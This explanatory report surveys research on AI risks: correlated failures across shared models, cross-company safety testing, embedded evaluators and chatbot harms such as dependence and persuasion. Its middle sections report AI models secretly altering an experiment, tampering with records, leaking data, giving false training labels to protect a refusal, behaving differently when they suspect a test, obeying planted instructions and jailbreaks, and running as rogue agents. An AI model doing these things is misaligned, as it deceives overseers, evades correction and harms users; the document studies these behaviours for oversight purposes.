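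For the study, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52, so applying more widely would have helped. But applicants would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The study doesn't show whether the games predict who does a job well, so some of these rejections may have been correct.

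The same records also show how much a study's findings depend on who chooses the question. Researchers at pymetrics had compared racial groups across all jobs combined and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues looked at each job separately, as the guidelines do. In 10.6% of jobs, the pass rate for Black applicants was less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, and the difference was statistically significant. To its credit, pymetrics had supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

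### Traders with the same false information

Shared behaviour can also move prices. Ross, So and colleagues at MIT and Harvard gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026). They set aside the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the rest across pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Having the same developer made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs the study could easily have missed a modest effect like the one Kim and colleagues found.

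They then simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Replacing random traders with AI agents kept the price closer to the true value. The agents' similarity helped here because they were all correct. Next, without changing the agents' data on the asset's value, the researchers gave every agent the same commentary, which falsely described that value as 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

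This experiment partly measured obedience, since the commentary included instructions. Each simulated market also used only one kind of model, so the results don't show how much a mixture would have helped. There is also some evidence that AI agents copy one another less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a test previously given to finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. That is reassuring about panics that spread from trader to trader, but less so about shared mistakes, because agents can make the same mistake without copying one another.

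### The case for sharing a model

A shared model may be better than the alternatives. If everyone switches from a system that is wrong 5% of the time to one that is wrong 2% of the time, there are fewer mistakes in total, even if they all coincide. In simulated job markets, Kim and colleagues found that firms hired the best people when each used the latest model from a different company, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones. When all firms used the same model, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from.

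*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can combine several algorithms. In its simulations, firms that all used the same combination hired better people than firms that each used a different algorithm, and firms that all used the same single algorithm did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much a hiring market can lose in its model, and concludes that the danger there does not seem grave.

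Sharing a model also makes repairs easier, because the supplier can correct it for every customer at once. But updates sent this way can also spread faults, as the CrowdStrike update did.

These arguments are persuasive about average quality, but weaker where people rely on a second opinion or where being turned down everywhere is much worse than being turned down once. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% of faults would together miss only 0.25%. If a bank runs the same model twice, the second run misses the same faults as the first, so the model would need to miss only 0.25% on its own to do as well.

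### Who asked, and who could measure it

University researchers did most of this work. The table gives the employers and funders behind four of the main studies.

| Study | Authors' employers | Funders |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021 | Cornell | US military research offices, National Science Foundation, Simons and MacArthur foundations |
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2022 | Stanford, Northeastern | National Science Foundation, the donor Open Philanthropy, computing credits from Stanford and Microsoft |
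| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Cornell, one independent author | National Science Foundation, a Cornell research centre, Meta, Amazon |
| Goel and colleagues, 2025 | German research institutes, IIIT Hyderabad, Stanford, the company Contextual AI | Tübingen AI Center, German research ministry, Open Philanthropy |

Developers sometimes support research on this problem. Meta and Amazon, some of whose models Kim and colleagues tested, gave research awards to one member of the team, and Amazon's award included free use of models for the study. Developers also study the problem within their own products, as Anthropic did when it found copies of Claude making identical choices.

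Measuring correlation between models is fairly easy. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both used answers that public leaderboards had already collected, and leaderboards could publish such comparisons regularly. Correlation between real decisions is harder to measure because it requires tracking the same person across companies. A vendor such as pymetrics can do this across its own customers. Doing it across several vendors would probably require a regulator with the power to demand records and protect people's privacy. New York City already requires audits of hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that little research has examined correlations across models or across employers that share models.

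Financial regulators have begun to discuss the risk. Gary Gensler raised it in 2022 as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Ross and colleagues, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, published a report on AI in December 2025 that covered the danger of institutions using similar models. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Regulators can use these registers to see whether many banks depend on one company, but not whether the banks' systems make the same mistakes. To find that out, a regulator could give every bank the same test cases and compare the errors, much as it already has banks work through the same imagined recession in a stress test.

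## Dangers in competitors' models

AI companies could compare each other's models by giving them all the same test, much as a regulator could compare banks' systems. A developer that shows a rival's model to be dangerous may win some of the rival's customers, so commercial interest should favour this research, whereas it discourages most of the studies described so far.

A developer usually has only paid access to a rival's model. Readers may dismiss an unfavorable finding about that model as marketing, even when it is correct. The rival can also respond by publishing faults in the developer's own model, since every current model has some.

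To see why the last problem matters, suppose that publishing a rival's fault moves $30 million of business from the rival to the publisher, but also makes customers warier of all AI, which costs each company $10 million. The first company to publish gains $20 million and its rival loses $40 million. If the rival then publishes a fault in return, it cuts its loss to $20 million and leaves the first company $20 million worse off than if neither had published. Two companies that foresee this may decide not to study each other's products.

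Even paid access depends on the rival's goodwill. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models because OpenAI's staff had broken the terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Later that month the two companies published tests of each other's models, which the rivals had never done before, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Agreeing to test each other reduces the problem of retaliation, since each company knows beforehand that the other will publish too. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies temporarily relaxed some of the filters and other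 protections around their models so that the testers could see more of how the models themselves behaved.

Each company chose its own tests. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, attempts at whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI checked whether Claude put its developer's rules above a user's, resisted attempts to get around its safeguards, invented facts or schemed.

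Neither company came out clearly ahead. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. VentureBeat reports that in both companies' results, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted misuse better than general chat models. In OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

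The companies admitted faults in their own products, which makes the results more believable than one-sided criticism would have been. But the exchange covered only models that were already on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month. It also required both companies' consent, and a developer that expected to do badly could refuse.

### Anthropic's tests of six developers' models

In 2026, Anthropic tested competitors' models without waiting for their developers' consent. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, and the lead author did the research on an Anthropic fellowship.

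The researchers wrote fictional situations in which an agent might misbehave, and an AI auditor played the people the agent dealt with. In one, the agent worked at an AI company and objected to an experiment on another model. It could refuse openly or secretly change the experiment. In another, the founder of a company that was closing down wanted help hiding from investors a payment to himself. A third tested whether the agent would leak confidential information when its employer published a misleading safety claim.

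In the fourth, simpler test, a model had to label whether another model had followed instructions. The labelling model had first learned that the developer would use an honest label to train away a refusal it might approve of. The table gives results for some of the models. The middle three columns show the number of runs out of 20, and the last shows the share of 90 attempts.

| Model | Secretly changed the experiment | Tampered with company records | Leaked information | Gave a false label |
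|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 13 | 0 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 | 6 | 1 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 0 | 20 | 1 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 1 | 17 | 0 | 14% |

Which developer looks worst depends on the test. Claude models did well on the company records and badly on the labels. When the researchers reversed the threat, so that the developer would train against the false label, Opus 4.8's rate of false labels fell from 74% to 3%. The model was evidently responding to what the developer would do with the label. Letting it decline to label the record reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

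By publishing the last column, Anthropic weakened the suspicion that the study was an advertisement. It also had a selfish reason to run that test, because a developer that uses its own models to grade training data needs to know whether the grades are honest. Once it had built the scenarios for Claude, running them on rivals' models took little extra work. Companies may be most likely to study each other's models in this way, as a by-product of tests they want for their own.

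Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They found the scenarios by trying variations on particular models until something went wrong, and worked on the research scenario mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model might have done just as badly in a variation nobody tried. The labelling test had the opposite bias, since every record showed a Claude model refusing on moral grounds, and other Claude models may be especially inclined to defend such refusals. The number of runs was also small. By the researchers' statistical method, a model that never leaked anything in 20 runs might still do so up to 16% of the time.

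Some limits come from working outside the company that made the model. In 12 of the 20 runs of the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, so its behaviour there may differ from its behaviour in real use. Anthropic could examine this problem directly in its own Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, the rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Competitors cannot do this with a closed model such as Gemini, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers.

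A tester also needs a standard of good behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their models should act, but Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, so they used Anthropic's document as a reference point. Google might reasonably object to having a competitor's rules applied to its product. As a next step, the researchers want a fixed set of shared scenarios that favours no developer.

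### What companies tell each other in private

A company can also warn its rivals without publishing anything. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse models, and worrying abilities.

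Companies that take part can expect useful warnings in return for their own, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Reporting privately also lets them avoid the public quarrel in the invented example. But customers can't use private warnings to choose a safer model, and outside researchers can't check whether a member fixed the fault. Competition law gives members another reason to be careful about what they discuss.

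The Forum also does not include some of the developers whose models its members know least about. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, three of the six developers in Anthropic's tests, were not members when the Forum announced the agreement. A member could still warn a non-member informally, but the agreement does not require this.

### Models that nobody can recall

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. If OpenAI finds a dangerous fault in a model it runs on its own computers, it can add a filter, close a user's account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it can't take back the copies people already have or stop users from training the safeguards out.

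In a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o. It rated R1 as much safer when a separate system screened the conversations, but a person who downloads R1 can run it without that system.

Whether a model is open affects what anyone can do after finding a fault in it, but doesn't by itself explain how the model behaves. In Anthropic's tests, the open models DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 tampered with company records in 20 and 17 runs, while two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, did so in 19 and 17.

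How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that recent open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that first appeared in a closed model in December 2026 would appear in a downloadable model between April and July 2027. Software companies would have those four to seven months to find and repair the weaknesses it could exploit. A closed developer's safeguards therefore delay some kinds of misuse more than they prevent them.

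American developers face few of the usual obstacles to studying a competitor here. They can download the model and examine its internal numbers, and nobody can cut off their access. They also have an unusually strong commercial motive, because free models take business from paid ones. That motive makes their findings easy to distrust, which makes tests by governments and by the Chinese laboratories themselves more valuable.

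In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, one of which was open-weight like DeepSeek's. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. Both results concern models that DeepSeek has since replaced.

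Chinese laboratories have also assessed risks in both their own and other developers' models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains open models, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. The institute tested Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and manipulation, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, but most were in the yellow zone for manipulation. The institute set the zone boundaries itself, and the models of mid-2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the absence of red results is weak evidence about current models.

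### Separating safety from trade policy

Official criticism of Chinese models, including CAISI's report, is partly about safety and partly about who should win the market. A model that obeys planted instructions is a danger to its users wherever its developer is based. The report also found that the DeepSeek models repeated more of the Chinese government's misleading claims, were less capable, and were often more expensive to run. The last two findings matter to buyers but aren't safety problems. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

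The Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on the same subject on 20 November 2026. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, the report says that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. It calls the trend a security risk and warns that removing the models later would take years. It recommends keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

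One way to sort such claims is to ask whether the recommendation would be the same for an American model with the same test results. A rule against using any model that readily obeys planted instructions would apply equally to American models, and would sometimes exclude them. A ban on Chinese models would depend on where a model was made, but it might still be justified, because a government can reasonably worry about depending on a rival power for software in its electricity grid, even if the current version passes every test. But replacing Chinese open models with American ones would not remove the main danger of open weights, since people could copy an American model and strip out its safeguards just as easily.

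Because the models are public, a university in a third country can check either government's test results by running the same tests and publishing what it finds. Nobody outside a company can check a closed model's training this way, or a model that the company uses only internally.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst failures may happen while the company is still using the model internally. The danger also depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. A rival that buys access to the finished product has the same problem. Apollo stood to gain from the change it recommended, but the attack on Hugging Face supports its case, because most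 of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had never planned to sell.

Companies have since given more outsiders access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate that attack, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace.

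OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. The table compares the five arrangements.

| Assessor | What it examines | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and from its use of AI in research | Anthropic can remove non-public information but can't block a report |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and later its monitoring | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
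| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine efforts to control them or their successors | Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

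METR has already reported on its work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

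Anthropic had no veto over METR's publications, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it could remove information from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it made the cuts to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the cuts, and list what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

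OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. If they are approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that allow Apollo to say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something and forbid OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable.

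Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the other long set of published terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December and is not paid. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

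That was the main complaint from other researchers, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz agreed that the programme fell short of the promise, but welcomed it because OpenAI had let the assessors in voluntarily.

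### Whether an outsider may compare companies

METR is the only one of these organisations with a place in both programmes. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given it access to their most capable internal models and to private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make one that would be very hard to stop.

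The report treated the four companies mostly as a group. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR writes that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It acknowledges here too that its need for good relations with companies influenced its choices. Its plan for the work, published in 2025, was already to assess whether the leading AI companies "in aggregate" posed a serious risk of losing control of their systems.

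A group average can hide large differences between companies. If three companies monitored 95% of their agents' work and a fourth monitored 15%, the average would be 75%, and each company could let readers assume that another was responsible for the shortfall. None would have much reason to improve until its own figure was published under its name.

The rules also made a fair comparison difficult. Until a company approved the release of its private information, it could leave the project without METR announcing it. A company with bad results could therefore have dropped out of the report without readers knowing it had taken part.

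The assessments announced since then don't solve this. Transluce's published terms concern one company and don't mention comparisons. METR's report on Anthropic covers other developers' pace of progress but not their safety. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated the recent pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times for all developers' models. One of METR's two possible explanations for the difference was that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low.

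Someone who has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI may well know which company monitors its agents better. METR would need each company's permission to use its private information in a published comparison. The company with worse monitoring would have a strong reason to refuse, unless both had agreed to the comparison before either knew the result.

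## Effects on users and society after release

A developer can study how its product affects users without anyone's permission. It stores their conversations, knows who comes back every day and who has left, and receives their complaints. Researchers call the study of AI systems in real use post-deployment research. Companies publish little of it. Few of the papers that Strauss and colleagues counted dealt with chatbots' influence on users' behaviour, and none of those covered addiction or how users form relationships with a chatbot.

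Outsiders have much less data. They can test a model, survey its users, read press reports of incidents, or study the few public collections of chat logs. Unlike the company's records, these sources would not show that a teenager who began by asking for help with homework was talking to the same chatbot for five hours a day six months later.

### When a finding becomes evidence

Strauss and colleagues call the companies' secrecy an economically rational response to lawsuits and competition, since detailed logs can reveal manipulative behaviour. A written study is riskier than logs. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant documents. A victim's lawyers would have to pay experts to find a pattern in raw logs, but they could simply read the jury a memo estimating, for example, that 2% of the company's teenage users become dependent.

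Companies that study whether their products harm users risk producing evidence that could be used against them, as Facebook did. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published the company's internal research on Instagram, in which 32% of teenage girls said the app made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Two years later, dozens of American states sued the company, by then called Meta, and quoted its internal documents.

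When a user dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, the company gets much less protection from not having studied the chatbot's risks, because the family knows whom to sue and can demand the conversation logs.

### Character.AI

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create chatbot characters and talk with them, often for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In late 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused him. Several other families also sued, and the company settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to Dupré (2026), *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*.

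The lawsuits probably helped change the product. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a step it called more conservative than many competitors' policies. But the lawsuits added little to public knowledge of emotional dependence, because a settlement ends a case before a court decides whether the chatbot caused the death, and the company's records can stay private.

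*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave risk scores to users it had flagged. With those scores and its records of months of conversations, the company could have compared users whose risk rose with similar users whose risk did not. But such a study would also have helped its opponents. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes a court notice in which state attorneys general accuse the company of marketing the service as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks".

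Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Lawsuits contributed, but Dupré notes that the company also earned too little to cover the service's running costs. In December a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

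The two bids total a little over $52 million, which illustrates a limit of liability, since a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $52 million sells a product that does $200 million of harm, the last $148 million costs its owners nothing, so they have no financial reason to pay for research that would prevent that part of the harm. Small companion-chatbot firms may therefore have less reason to study dependence than OpenAI or Google, even if their users are at greater risk.

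### Emotional dependence on ChatGPT

Academics studied emotional dependence on chatbots before the large developers published on it. Research on Replika, a companion chatbot, found that dependent users often saw it as having needs and emotions they had to attend to. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two much larger studies of ChatGPT. Seven of the eleven authors worked at MIT and four at OpenAI, which also provided its usage data.

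In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or affection, so that no person had to read them. They also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among the heavy users, most people rarely or never showed most of these signs. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

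Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the second study, a randomised trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished and received $100 each, about $98,000 in all.

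Allowing for time spent, people who used the engaging voice scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than people who used text, with a coefficient of −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. This advantage faded with longer daily use. People who spent more time each day with any version ended the month lonelier (coefficient 0.03) and more dependent (0.10), and they socialised less with other people (−0.05).

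The trial doesn't show that long use caused these changes. Participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the month, but Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they could not rule out causes such as holidays or the season. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of chatting a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, so they were quite unlike the teenagers in the Character.AI lawsuits.

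The two studies together show why the company's data matter. Phang and colleagues put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at more than 400 million. If one in a thousand became seriously dependent, that would be 400,000 people, but a random sample of 981 users would include only about one of them. Finding the rest would require access to the logs. But the logs are also incomplete. OpenAI did not know most users' gender or what was happening in their lives, so when someone's conversations became more emotional, the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the chatbot or something else, such as a divorce.

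### Persuasion

Outsiders have done better on persuasion because they can measure it without a company's logs, though they need access to some models and many volunteers. Academics were studying AI-written political messages by 2023, and Anthropic published its own measurements of persuasiveness in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and four universities ran the largest experiments, with money from the British government and the Leverhulme Trust, a charity. *Science* published them in December 2025.

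In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 positions and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group, they moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. In a follow-up with one model, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

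The researchers also compared ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 |

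The small effect of tailoring should ease the common fear that AI will win elections by exploiting each voter's personality. The result in the first row is more worrying. OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o after the basic model was built, and the new version was more persuasive but less accurate. When it was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive, since telling another model to invent facts did not make it more convincing. The models may run out of good evidence when pushed to supply a lot of it.

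Human experts offer little defence against persuasive AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive.

All of this measures the effect of one conversation. The effect on a country also depends on how many people have such conversations, which outsiders cannot count. AISI says in *How do AI models persuade?* that it is unclear whether people would choose to hold long, fact-filled political discussions outside an experiment. A developer could count these discussions in its own logs and check whether its chatbot tends to push users in one direction. The results would be uncomfortable to publish in an election year. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability under its main safety framework,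 and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

### What companies publish about their users

Companies publish some research of this kind. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations, removes personal details and groups similar ones, so that staff see only the groups. The company uses it for regular reports on which jobs and tasks people use Claude for. Strauss and colleagues objected that Clio covered people using Anthropic's app but left out business customers who connect to Claude through their own software. Anthropic added those customers to its economic reports in September 2025.

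Anthropic has also studied emotional use. In June 2025 it reported that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional in nature, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. In a more critical study in January 2026, Anthropic and outside co-authors searched 1.5 million conversations for cases in which Claude might leave a user less able to think or act independently. About one conversation in 1,300 had a serious potential to distort the user's beliefs. Such conversations had become more common since late 2024, and users tended to rate them more highly than others. Training a model only to please users would therefore risk making the problem worse.

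Fear of creating evidence for lawsuits does not always stop a company from publishing research. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With more than 800 million weekly users, each figure meant over a million people. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide were suing OpenAI at the time, so its lawyers had good reason to object to publication. The company presented the figures alongside improvements to its model, and may have hoped that they would help its reputation.

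These studies mostly cover what happens in a conversation, such as how often people ask for medical advice or call the chatbot a friend. They can't show whether the advice worked, or whether the user saw less of their other friends the following year. Someone who stops using ChatGPT disappears from OpenAI's data, whether they recovered from a dependence or moved to a competitor. The data also leaves out people affected by someone else's use, such as the husband of a heavy user or a student whose classmates let a chatbot do their share of a group project.

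A company could study how its product affects people by following volunteers for several years, including some who don't use the product. But models change every few months, so by the time the results came in, the company would no longer be selling the model it had studied. The results would then be less useful to the company, though still as useful to the public.

### Slow effects that no single product causes

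Some changes, such as deskilling, may be too gradual and widespread to appear in any company's data. A study of four Polish clinics, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, followed experienced doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which they found at least one growth that can become cancerous fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall.

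If a doctor misses a growth because of such a decline, the patient would struggle to sue the software's maker. The software was off during the examination, it had probably helped other patients, and nobody could show that the doctor would have seen that growth two years earlier.

People could also gradually lose influence over their institutions as AI replaces them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI takes over more of this work, leaders have less to fear from people who withdraw their cooperation. The result can be bad even if each replacement looks sensible by itself and no AI seeks power.

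The argument is plausible, but it is a theory about the future and gives no estimate of how fast the change would happen. People would still have votes, property and courts, and AI could help them watch their governments more closely. The argument depends on whether those protections would last once the economy no longer needed human cooperation. Answering that question would take historical research and measurements across whole countries, which a developer is poorly placed to do and has little commercial reason to fund.

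Liability gives AI companies little reason to study harms that are spread across society. Suppose a shared decline in skills costs a country $10 billion, and one developer supplies a fifth of the AI in use and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever having to pay for its share. Its expected liability is 0.001 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $2 million, and a serious ten-year study could easily cost more.

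Courts have sometimes allowed claims despite the problem of many producers. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed a woman to sue several makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she couldn't tell which company had made the pills. Each maker's payment would depend on its share of the market. But she had a tumour, the pills were interchangeable, and the link between drug and disease was well established. A person who writes or reasons slightly worse than they would have without AI has no comparable injury to show a court. Most such people also chose to use the tool and gained something from it.

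### Giving researchers access

The most detailed proposal for opening up companies' data, from Strauss and colleagues, borrows from financial market rules. For high-risk uses, a company would provide three data feeds: privacy-protected event logs, records of the steps the system took, and a description of each model version and its training. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors could see more if they signed confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand any data.

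The proposal by Strauss and colleagues includes legal protection for AI companies that share data and for researchers who examine it. American banks have similar protection. They must report suspicious transactions to the government, and the law protects them from being sued for reports made in good faith. In 2024 more than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a narrower protection, a promise not to sue or ban people who test their models for faults in good faith. The legal protection for companies would need to cover only the act of sharing data, not any harm the data reveals. Otherwise a company could escape a lawsuit over the harm by disclosing the evidence first.

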